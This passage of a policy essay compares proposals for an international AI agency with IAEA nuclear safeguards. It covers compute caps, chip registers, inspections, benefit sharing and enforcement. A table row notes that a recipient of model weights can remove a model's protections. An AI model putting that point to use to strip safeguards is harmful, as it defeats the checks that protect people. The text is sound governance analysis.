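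Scharre's checks are closer to safeguards than O'Keefe's because they start with chips and data centres, which inspectors can count. O'Keefe's members mainly have to show that they regulate models well, which is a matter of safety. Scharre also offers members a narrower reward. They would use the models through apps or online interfaces, so the supplier could monitor their use and would keep the weights, whereas O'Keefe's members could also buy the chips. Scharre is as open as O'Keefe about the exchange, so his proposal is also bundling, but he gives far less detail on its terms.

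Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, doubted in the same article that the offer would attract many states. He agreed that assistance draws most governments to the IAEA, but he saw no clear market failure that would keep AI from spreading without such an agency.

His doubt was reasonable in 2023, when companies were eager to sell their best models abroad. It is less reasonable now that governments sometimes restrict the most capable models, as in Accascina's example. A country left out would have a reason to accept some controls in exchange for guaranteed access.

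### When a leader gains by sharing

In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager (2022) use a mathematical model to show when a country with a lead in AI might have reason to give technology to a rival. The model has two states, a leader and a laggard. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1 and produces a discovery with probability ν. Each discovery by the more advanced state has a probability θ of leading to "transformative AI" and ending the race. The winner then gains τ in every later period, and the other state loses κ. Research also causes an accident with probability φ, and each accident reduces both states' payoffs by λ.

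Ordinary discoveries are also valuable. Each is worth α per period to a state that has it alone, or α/2 to each state if both have it. Under the bargain, the laggard stops research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, they stop cooperating permanently.

In one of their examples, α = 0.9, ν = 0.4, θ = 0.1, λφ = 0.25, τ = 1 and κ = 4. Suppose the leader has five discoveries and the laggard has three of them. Before research costs and accidents, they earn per period

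leader: 3 × 0.45 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.15

laggard: 3 × 0.45 = 1.35

The leader now makes a sixth discovery. If it keeps everything to itself, its earnings rise to 4.05. If it gives the laggard the fourth discovery, its earnings rise only to 3.60, so sharing costs the leader 0.45 per period. In exchange, it avoids accidents from the laggard's research, which would cost it an average of 0.25 per period. It also removes the risk of losing the race, which would mean paying 4 per period instead of gaining 1. The laggard gives up its chance of winning, but its earnings rise to 1.80 and it saves the research cost of 1.

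Whether both states accept the bargain depends on how far behind the laggard is. With these numbers, a laggard only one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is two behind, both states prefer the bargain. If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses to share because it will probably win anyway. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

The outcome also depends on the value of ordinary discoveries. If it is low, a large gap prevents a race, because a laggard that far behind gives up or accepts a deal. If it is too high, the states race however large the gap. Surprisingly, higher stakes can help. In the example, the leader refuses to share whatever the gap if the loser's penalty is only 1 per period instead of 4.

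Paying the laggard to stay out of the race works in some cases where sharing knowledge does not, but the leader would keep pulling ahead and could stop paying once the laggard was no longer a threat. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that there are only two states, that they can agree on what counts as one discovery, and that the laggard can use ordinary AI without getting much closer to transformative AI. The last is the hardest to accept, because a model that writes good software can also help with AI research. Civilian nuclear technology has a similar problem, but a reactor operator still needs separate steps to make a bomb.

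The basic model also assumes that each state can see what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption in two variants. If the laggard can do research in secret, the bargain still holds in some cases, such as when transformative AI is probably a long way off or accidents would be very harmful. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can agree on a fixed schedule of transfers, though the deal may collapse if a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing new to hand over. The bargain therefore does not always depend on inspectors. The IAEA function it relies on most is assistance, exchanged for a promise of restraint.

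The model gives only limited support to Chips for Peace. O'Keefe wants the benefits to go especially to countries in the Global South, most of which are too far behind to win a race. Where the Goldilocks effect applies, a leader would have no selfish reason to keep sharing with them. O'Keefe gives other reasons for sharing, including fairness and competition with China's offers of technology, but these depend on the leader's continuing goodwill. China is the country most like the laggard in the model, and O'Keefe leaves open whether it would be a member.

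### Did civilian nuclear help spread weapons?

Governments have exchanged nuclear technology for promises of peaceful use since the 1950s, so there is evidence on how such bargains turn out. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann analysed data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. According to the Rising Powers Initiative, his later book describes cases such as American assistance to Iran from 1957 to 1979 and French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq from 1975 to 1981.

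In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's own assistance and found a similar link for countries that received technical help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. This complicates the case for an AI agency that, like the IAEA, combines assistance with inspection. But the finding concerns the help most closely related to weapons, so it doesn't count against the IAEA's work on cancer care.

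In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the United States could not properly screen the IAEA's technical cooperation programme. The Department of Energy had reviewed 1,565 proposed projects for proliferation risks between 1998 and 2006, but had seen only the titles of 97 per cent of them. The auditors also objected that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which the United States listed as state sponsors of terrorism, had received more than $55 million through the programme between 1997 and 2007. These findings do not prove that any project contributed to a weapon, but they show that a major donor knew little about the projects it helped fund.

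By contrast, Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finds that countries operating or building nuclear power reactors were not significantly more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons. Among countries that did have a weapons programme, those with nuclear energy were not significantly more likely to succeed.

Miller accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes a country technically more able to build a bomb, but he argues that political effects work against this. Foreign intelligence agencies watch such a country more closely, and its regular purchases abroad give them chances to infiltrate the programme. Its plants usually come under safeguards, and it has more to lose from sanctions.

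The two sides partly measure different things. A country can receive nuclear help without building a power station, as Iraq did when it bought a research reactor from France. Fuhrmann therefore counts Iraq as a recipient of assistance, but Iraq does not have an energy programme by Miller's definition.

Few countries have ever started a weapons programme, so a study that finds recipients of assistance "not significantly more likely" to start one could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even a large relative effect may involve few countries. In an invented example, if 2 in 100 countries without help started a programme and 4 in 100 with help did, assistance would have doubled the risk, but 96 of the 100 recipients would still not have started one. Stafford and Trager cite an estimate that about 40 countries are capable of building nuclear weapons, of which nine have done so.

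The harder dispute is whether civilian nuclear assistance causes governments to seek weapons. A government may ask for civilian help because it already wants a bomb. A country with a dangerous neighbour may want a weapon and also have an ally willing to sell it a reactor. Researchers can try to allow for such differences statistically, but they cannot observe a government's private intentions.

The conditions that come with assistance may also reduce the risk. Stafford and Trager note that in Fuhrmann's study, countries in the NPT were less likely to start a weapons programme. They also cite a 2020 study by Rebecca Davis Gibbons, which found that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some countries to join the treaty. Most major suppliers began to require nonproliferation commitments after India's nuclear explosion in 1974. A reactor sale could therefore make a country less willing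 to build a bomb even though it increased the country's ability to build one.

The evidence gives suppliers good reason to be careful with the kinds of assistance most directly useful for making weapons, though it does not show that assistance generally spreads weapons. It also suggests that the risk depends largely on the conditions attached to the assistance, which suppliers sometimes relax.

### The US-Saudi agreement

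In July 2026 the United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia. According to NPR's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026), the agreement gives American companies priority access to the Saudi nuclear energy programme, and the US Energy Department expects it to be worth billions of dollars. It does not prohibit Saudi Arabia from enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, but it does not oblige the United States to supply the technology for either. It also does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol, which would let IAEA inspectors look for undeclared nuclear activity.

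The United States had asked for more in a similar 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *트럼프, 사우디 ‘우라늄 농축 허용’ 핵협정 추진*, a South Korean news report, the Emirates accepted stronger IAEA oversight and gave up enrichment and reprocessing. Nuclear experts call those terms the "gold standard".

Saudi Arabia will still have inspections. It recently signed up to a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and a separate US-Saudi text adds short-notice visits, with the same notice periods as the Additional Protocol. But Reuters' *UN nuclear watchdog chief* (2026) reports that the text allows such visits only at declared sites. Inspectors could visit a known enrichment plant at short notice but would have no comparable right to look for a secret one.

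Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, called this outcome "very satisfactory" on 18 November 2026. The Agency's board approved the text soon afterwards, according to diplomats, but the US Congress had not yet approved the main agreement. In Gulf News' *US Saudi nuclear agreement 'satisfactory': IAEA* (2026), Grossi argues that the Agency will get information about, and access to, any Saudi sites for enrichment, reprocessing, conversion and fuel fabrication. He said Saudi Arabia had also voluntarily agreed to further verification measures. He is right that this is more than a comprehensive agreement alone would provide, though his candidacy for UN Secretary-General also depends on the United States.

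Spencer Toohill's *What The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Means for the American Nuclear Industry* (2025) defended the planned agreement before its terms were public. It argued that a Saudi deal with another country would bring less scrutiny, and that exports would help an American industry that has lost much of the world market to Russia. Both arguments may be correct, but they also explain why Saudi Arabia could hold out for easier terms, since a buyer with several possible suppliers can refuse conditions it would have to accept from a sole supplier. Miller mentions studies that describe such competition as a "race to the bottom" in export standards.

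President Trump said the deal depended on Saudi Arabia normalising relations with Israel, so Washington probably had diplomatic as well as commercial motives. Both meant it wanted something from the buyer besides compliance. The concession may also affect other negotiations. Matthew Bunn, a proliferation expert at Harvard, told NPR that Iran would be less likely to accept intrusive inspections if Saudi Arabia did not have to.

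Chip exporters could face the same temptation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, recommended that the United States use chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states", but also warned that overly strict controls would cut American companies off from major markets. If a large customer broke the rules of Chips for Peace, expelling it would cost those companies sales, and its government could threaten to buy from China instead. Members would need to agree in advance on what happens after a breach, because they would be reluctant to decide this when a big contract was at stake.

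### What a supplier could take back

Expulsion is an effective penalty only if the expelled state loses something. O'Keefe warns that badly designed benefit sharing could let a state leave the agreement and keep the compute and model weights it had received. The main kinds of AI assistance differ greatly in how much a departing state could keep.

| What the supplier shares | What it can withdraw after a breach | Effect on dangerous capability |
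|---|---|---|
| Chips | New deliveries and support, but not chips already installed abroad | Large, since the owner can train its own models |
| Remote access to a model | Future use, almost immediately | Limited if the supplier monitors use and blocks dangerous requests |
| Model weights | Nothing, once the recipient has a copy | Large for a capable model, since the recipient can remove the model protections |
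| Safety methods | Nothing | Usually small, but some methods also make models more useful |

As with reactors, a supplier can refuse to send more chips but cannot easily retrieve those it has delivered. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips trained a model in 90 days. A member that bought 10,000 of those chips and was then expelled could still repeat the training run in about 900 days, if the chips kept working and nobody interfered. That would give other countries time to respond, and the model would probably be well behind the frontier by then. A member expelled with 100,000 chips would need only 90 days.

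Keeping foreign owners in charge of the equipment offers only limited protection. Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that Andrea Stricker of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, told CNN that nobody could guarantee that Saudi Arabia would not nationalise an enrichment plant on its territory. A government could seize an American-owned data centre just as easily. O'Keefe mentions mechanisms built into chips that might prevent certain risky uses, but calls them speculative. AI Frontiers doubts that suppliers can control chips tightly enough.

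Remote access is much easier to withdraw, because the supplier keeps the weights and can close an account within minutes. CNAS (2025), the think tank where Scharre works, recommended that the United States support access to useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier compute. For example, a hospital that uses a foreign model to read scans does not need a chip cluster that could train a dangerous model. After losing access, users would keep what they had learned and could use the model's answers to train another model.

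But assistance is less attractive to the recipient if the supplier can easily withdraw it. If a country's hospitals and ministries depended on a foreign model, the supplier's government could switch it off during an unrelated trade dispute. Stafford and Trager mention access through an online interface, alongside cash payments, as a way to reward the laggard without teaching it how the technology works. Such access would therefore have the same weakness as cash payments in their model, where the laggard falls behind and the leader eventually has no reason to keep providing the reward.

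O'Keefe therefore wants nearly the opposite of what Stafford and Trager want from assistance. If a state breaks the agreement, O'Keefe wants it to leave with as little as possible, whereas the bargain in Stafford and Trager's model holds because the laggard keeps enough knowledge to resume the race. Remote access suits a country with no prospect of building frontier models, provided that the agreement protects it from arbitrary cut-offs, but a close rival would probably demand something it could keep.

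Model weights would meet that demand, but they are the riskiest thing to share. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that a recipient of missile technology can keep, use and pass on the knowledge after a single transfer. The same is true of weights. Scharre warned that it would take only one person to leak a model. A supplier could still share the weights of a weak or specialised model, such as one for weather forecasting, because it would not mind much if they spread.

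Safety methods also cannot be taken back once shared, but a supplier would seldom want to take them back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a state that found a way to keep AI aligned with human intentions could share it to signal that it wanted to avoid a race, and that other states would probably adopt it. The paper cites a nuclear precedent: the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States was safer if nobody could launch a Soviet missile without permission.

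Some safety methods are risky to share. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to a government planning cyberattacks, and explaining a complex method might reveal how the supplier's best models work. But a method that mainly prevents accidents would make a poor reward for compliance. Withholding it from a state that broke the rules would increase the risk of an accident that could harm the supplier's own citizens, so the supplier would do better to share such methods without conditions.

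## Treaties to cap or halt advanced AI development

O'Keefe and Scharre want states to keep developing AI under common rules, while other researchers want a treaty that would limit or stop development of the most capable models. These treaty proposals are most like IAEA safeguards when their main rule limits a quantity that inspectors can check.

### The limits in the 2025 draft agreement

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a complete treaty in fifteen articles by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that superintelligence built with present methods could cause human extinction, and they want to postpone it until researchers know how to control it, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead the treaty's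 coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work.

The draft limits the compute used to train a model and the size of chip clusters. It measures cluster size in H100s, which are AI chips made by Nvidia.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
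| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Owning a chip cluster | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Declaration and a monitored site |

Scher and colleagues call the numbers their best guess. The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, the level above which Trager and colleagues might require a licence. This is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, many of which anyone can download, but could not train them much further.

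The cluster limit fits the training limits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed in a low-precision format, they perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would reach the reporting threshold in

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^5 seconds,

or about a week. They would need two years to reach the ban. The owner of a small hidden cluster could therefore break the reporting rule easily, but would need a lot of patience to break the ban.

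Better training methods would undermine this calculation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years, or nine days on the same 16 chips. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training and better AI chips.

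The draft treaty departs from the safeguards model by restricting research. The Additional Protocol requires states to declare some nuclear research but does not forbid it. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials could interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. These checks produce nothing like a nuclear material balance, and a few people developing a new method on ordinary computers would be very hard to find.

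### Declarations, inspections and breaches

Within 120 days, each state would give the Technical Body a register of its larger clusters, with locations, chip types, quantities and serial numbers where available. The state would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Even a broken chip would stay on the register until the Technical Body had certified its destruction. Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factory.

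This is close to nuclear accounting, except that chip use would be monitored continuously. Each declared site would have inspectors, cameras and power meters, and the Technical Body could rerun a declared job to check whether the operator had described it truthfully. It could also require slower cables between chips, since training needs much faster connections than answering users' questions does. If it still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

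Scher and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, as a precedent for a permanent presence. But the commission is a national safety regulator working on its own territory, so it does not show that a state would accept foreign inspectors on the same terms. They also cite a better precedent, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of each other's former missile factories but not go inside.

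If a member suspected a hidden site, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. To compensate, the draft lets both countries rely on their intelligence services and gives them, but not other members, everything the Technical Body learns. The United States and China would therefore know about a French company's declared training runs, whereas the IAEA keeps comparable details from its member states.

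A state accused of a breach would have five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. Any member could also take Protective Actions on its own if it had credible evidence, even against a state that had never joined. The member should normally try sanctions and the UN Security Council first, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The IAEA has no power comparable to Protective Actions, which in practice only states with strong armed forces could carry out.

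The treaty would be harder to leave than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its larger clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

### Permission instead of assistance

Beyond mutual restraint, members would get permission to own and make AI chips under supervision. Chip sales between members would carry a presumption of approval, and sales to non-members a presumption of refusal. Members could keep using existing models, and the Technical Body could exempt safe projects, such as medical ones, from the limits. Similarly, a state under comprehensive safeguards may run reactors as long as it lets inspectors account for the fuel.

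None of this is assistance in the IAEA's sense. Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure as a possible incentive to join, but no article requires anyone to train officials or pay for a poorer country's computing.

The draft includes a compulsory safety review, with a penalty, for training runs below the ban, a power the IAEA has never had for reactors in general. The Technical Body could test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and use the results to revise the limits. American and Chinese inspectors would each have to approve such a run in writing, and the Technical Body could pause it on seeing "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The draft does not define "worrisome". This is bundling, because the text states the power openly, but a government would be wrong to think it was agreeing only to a chip count.

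### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in which safety judgements have a much larger role. A developer that crossed the treaty's compute threshold would come under the oversight of the AI safety institutes, but would not be in breach. The institutes would set and revise the threshold. The proposal gives no figure for it, but its survey of earlier proposals found thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP.

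The institutes or other public bodies would periodically test any model above the threshold during its development, with access to at least some of its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the company's information security and its "safety culture", a term from the nuclear industry, where the IAEA assesses it through visits and interviews. If the institutes decided a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states in the treaty would have to ensure that its development paused.

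The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and would need both the United States and China to take part. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states, but they leave enforcement to governments. They consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives for joining, but include neither in their list of provisions.

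### From a safety finding to a breach

The following invented case shows how a judgement about safety would become a judgement about compliance.

1. A company's training run passes the threshold, as its chip records and job logs show.
2. A safety institute tests the unfinished model, which gives useful help with 30 out of 100 tasks involved in making a pathogen.
3. The institute decides that this is an unacceptable risk.
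4. The company's government now has a duty to make it pause.
5. Inspectors find that the chips are still training the model, so the government is in breach.

Without judging the danger, inspectors can check the size of the run and whether training has stopped. But whether there was a breach depends on the institute's decision that 30 tasks were too many. A government could accept every measurement and still deny that it had broken the treaty by arguing that the institute was wrong.

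Test results can be disputed on many grounds. Changing the wording of a question can change a model's score considerably, and the UK's institute has stated that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a novice build a weapon. He suggests more convincing tests, such as a randomised trial in which non-experts try to build one with a model's help. The result would be harder to dispute, but the trial would probably take months.

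Under the treaty, the institutes must be convinced that the risk is acceptable, so inconclusive evidence could be enough for a pause. An institute may get the deepest access only to models developed in its own country. China might then have to trust an American institute's verdict on an American model, and vice versa. The proposal does not explain what happens if two institutes disagree.

A numerical limit on cluster size leaves less room for argument about whether someone has broken it. If inspectors find 24 H100s in a building where the owner has declared none, the owner might claim that they are two clusters of 12. But the draft by Scher and colleagues counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place or joined by a fast enough connection. It also specifies how to count operations at different levels of precision. Disputes would remain, for example over which chips count as AI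 chips, a definition the draft leaves to an annex.

The draft treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove danger or bad intentions. Scher and colleagues compare the caps with the 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Numerical limits avoid disputes over the meaning of words.

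A cap still requires a safety judgement, but negotiators make it once, for everyone, when they set the threshold. The IAEA did much the same in setting 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity. The cap therefore forbids some harmless large models and permits any dangerous small ones. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict these before training. Their proposal also lets the head of the Technical Body change a threshold for 30 days in an emergency. If this happened halfway through a company's training run, the company would probably see the change as a judgement on its model.

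### Detection, consent and enforcement

A treaty with clear limits can still fail if inspectors miss a violation, a government stops cooperating, or nobody acts on what the inspectors report. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) examines three cases that together include all of these failures. One concerns the IAEA in Iran, and the other two concern the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in Syria and Russia.

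Iran began a secret nuclear programme around 2000 that at first went undetected. According to Wasil, Iranian whistleblowers revealed it, and IAEA inspectors then established the violation. Scher and colleagues also expect to depend on informants, and would offer them asylum. They think intelligence services can probably find a site with 10,000 H100 chips, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. They estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so the first chip registers would be hard to check.

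After UN sanctions, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and accept extensive inspections under a deal that took effect in 2016. Two years later the United States withdrew from the deal and reimposed sanctions. The first Trump administration considered the inspections too weak, among other complaints, while the deal's supporters rejected its claims. Better inspections alone might not have saved the agreement, because it had become a partisan issue in Washington.

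Syria is the clearest failure of enforcement. In 2021 the OPCW found that Syria had violated the ban on chemical weapons and suspended its privileges, but stricter measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia supported Syria and had a veto. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed sanctions, but Wasil notes that there was no official OPCW investigation. Russia could dismiss the accusation more easily because it came from a government that was arming Ukraine rather than from the OPCW.

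The draft agreement would have the same weakness, because each of its two most important members could veto a finding against itself. Wasil concludes that compliance will vary with politics. He therefore thinks an AI agreement should aim to gain time for research, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, rather than delay advanced AI forever.

### Iran since June 2025

Just before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA had a precise estimate of the country's most sensitive material. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) gives it as 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. With 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as the significant quantity, that is

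440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities.

The IAEA has not been able to verify Iran's uranium stockpile since. It has also never seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began before they could. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, reports that the plant's exact location was still unconfirmed in November 2026.

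A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks again hit nuclear facilities. In September inspectors visited the power station at Bushehr but had no access to other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The same month the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, for the first time in 20 years. On 13 November the Agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Libnanews points out that this does not prove diversion.

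Iran and Western governments disagree about who is to blame for the disruption to inspections. Grossi called access "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met (Asharq Al-Awsat). Grossi has suggested gradual steps towards normal inspections.

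Iran still has a legal duty to admit inspectors, but in practice it has withdrawn its consent. As a result, detection broke down, and the Agency can no longer measure the declared stockpile as it did until the attacks. Enforcement has not restored access. The bombing damaged the plants but left inspectors without reliable knowledge of the uranium, and the referral to the Security Council came about 15 months later.

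This is awkward for the draft AI agreement, which cites the June 2025 strikes as a precedent for Protective Actions, though Scher and colleagues add that a precedent shows only that states can take a measure, not that it works. Under their draft, a military action ends once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, or once the attacker decides that the threat is over. Certification would require the kind of access that the IAEA lost in Iran. If a strike on a data centre left 3,000 H100s unaccounted for, whoever had them could pass the 10^24 limit in about four days, given enough power and a fast network.

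Enforcement of an AI treaty would also have to be much faster. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach the limit in under three hours. Exceeding the limit would not produce a superintelligence, but the same chips could complete a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. The draft's deadlines of 24 hours and five days are more realistic than 15 months, but they would work only if the United States and China agreed quickly.

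### Are such treaties attainable, and how intrusive would they be?

Scher and colleagues answer several objections they expect, the most obvious being that the United States and China would never sign. They concede that neither was worried enough in mid-2025, but believe that leaders who understood the danger would act, because even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. They also outline a gradual route, starting with a joint declaration and some exchange of information. Their answer depends on governments accepting the estimate of the risk, and American opposition to a global regulator in September 2026 suggests that the US government has not.

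Other researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues also consider treaties out of reach for now, because the great powers compete, their AI policies differ and negotiations are slow. These researchers would rather strengthen existing bodies and voluntary standards. Scholefield and colleagues reply that the risks are too severe, and cross borders too easily, for voluntary measures to be enough. They accept that the public may respond only after AI has done concrete harm, so in the meantime they want companies to report incidents.

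Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to pause until a model looks dangerous, because nobody can predict when that will be, and because once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments must control its use as well. The same objection applies to the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which lets development continue until the institutes find a serious risk. An advantage of that treaty is that governments would have to stop a company only when there is a reason to stop that particular company.

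The draft agreement relies on a judgement from August 2025 that people could not obviously use the models of the time to bring superintelligence much closer. Models have improved a good deal since then. If the judgement no longer holds, inspectors would need to know what people are doing with existing models, as well as whether chips are training new ones. That would be more intrusive, and the draft expresses uncertainty about how well it could work.

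They expect some readers to fear that the plan would help authoritarian governments, since it gathers chips in monitored places and tracks researchers. They think the present course is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. To prevent abuse, they suggest narrow powers, multilateral control and openness. They also admit that inspections might leak secrets and that the United States would give up its lead. The comparison with the present course won't persuade someone who doubts that superintelligence is near, and a government could misuse a list of its AI researchers whether or not it is.

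The opposite objection is that the draft is too lenient, because a state that kept its chips could break out quickly. If states destroyed their AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI and are optimistic that close monitoring would be enough if governments are willing to enforce the rules.

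## The proposals compared by intrusiveness, consent and assistance

The proposals for an AI agency range from a UN testing unit that companies could ignore to a treaty that would allow military strikes on data centres. The table sorts eleven of them by the powers they would grant, regardless of their names, and runs roughly from most voluntary to most compulsory. "Safeguards-style" means compulsory checks on a quantity, like those the IAEA makes on nuclear material.

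| Proposal | What outsiders check | Who triggers the check, and can the host refuse? | Who sees the result | Penalty | What the inspected party receives | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guterres's framework (2026) | How each country manages AI risks | Each country; yes | Unclear | None | Help with testing, perhaps money from a fund | Safety, with assistance offered separately |
| Accascina's UN unit (2026) | What a model can do before release | The laboratory; yes | Unclear | Loss of a credential | A credential | Safety, argued from safeguards (mild conflation) |
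| World Internet Conference platform (2025) | How well countries keep their commitments | The platform; unclear | The public | A poor reputation | A good reputation | Safety, partly argued from safeguards (mild conflation) |
| Altman's forum (July 2026) | Capabilities and risks | Unclear | Unclear | Probably loss of access | Access to AI technology | Open bundle of safety and assistance |
| International AI Organization (2023) | How states regulate civilian AI | The state, by applying; yes, at a cost in trade | Member states, through the certificate | Import bans, perhaps no chips | Market access, help for regulators | Open bundle of safety and assistance |
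| Chips for Peace (2024) | How members regulate frontier models | Unclear, but a state need not join | Unclear | Expulsion, loss of chips and models | Models, computing, training or cash | Open bundle of safety, assistance and export controls |
| Scharre's regime (2023) | Chips, data centres and large training runs | The regime; unclear | Unclear | Probably loss of access | Remote access to models | Open bundle of safeguards-style checks and assistance |
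| UN advisory body's possible agency (2024) | Dangerous systems, misuse, states' compliance | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Nothing listed | Bundle without stated terms |
| OpenAI's authority (2023) | Compute, models and security | The authority; no | Unclear | Limits on deployment | Nothing offered | Conflation of safeguards and safety |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025) | Dangerous capabilities above a compute threshold | Safety institutes; a developer cannot | The institutes and the governments that must act | An enforced pause | Mutual restraint | Safety, openly made compulsory |
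| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues (2025) | Chips, training runs and research | The Technical Body; not for routine checks | The United States and China see everything | Sanctions, up to military strikes | Supervised use of chips, mutual restraint | Open bundle, mainly safeguards-style |

This selected sample favours proposals that describe an agency or agreement in some detail, so it probably understates how common conflation is in speeches and news reports. Seven of the eleven proposals leave unclear who would see the results, although this largely determines whether a company will speak frankly and whether a rival will feel reassured. OpenAI's proposed authority and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would both force developers to submit models for testing, but neither offers technology in return. The IAEA's 1956 Statute combined compulsory safety checks with supply. Chips for Peace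 comes closest to this, but leaves open whether a member could refuse an inspection.

Hatz's 2025 review of 43 works gives a rough idea of how often researchers list the functions together. She gives no count, but she cites five works that present the IAEA as a promising model and four others for a list that runs from setting safety standards to implementing safeguards. These nine are about a fifth of the 43, if all nine are in her sample. The true number could be higher or lower, because Hatz summarises the works in groups and does not say which functions each one discusses. A work can also list the functions together without conflating them, and three of the nine are among those that, according to Hatz, deliberately combine lessons from several institutions.

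Mixing the functions without saying so hides three conflicts between them, over secrets, candour and the spread of technology.

### Reassurance and secrecy

Inspectors have to see enough to show that a state is keeping its promise, but they may also see things that would help a rival win a war or a race. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. It adds that the usual explanation, that states fear secret cheating, doesn't explain why states hardly ever remove this fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

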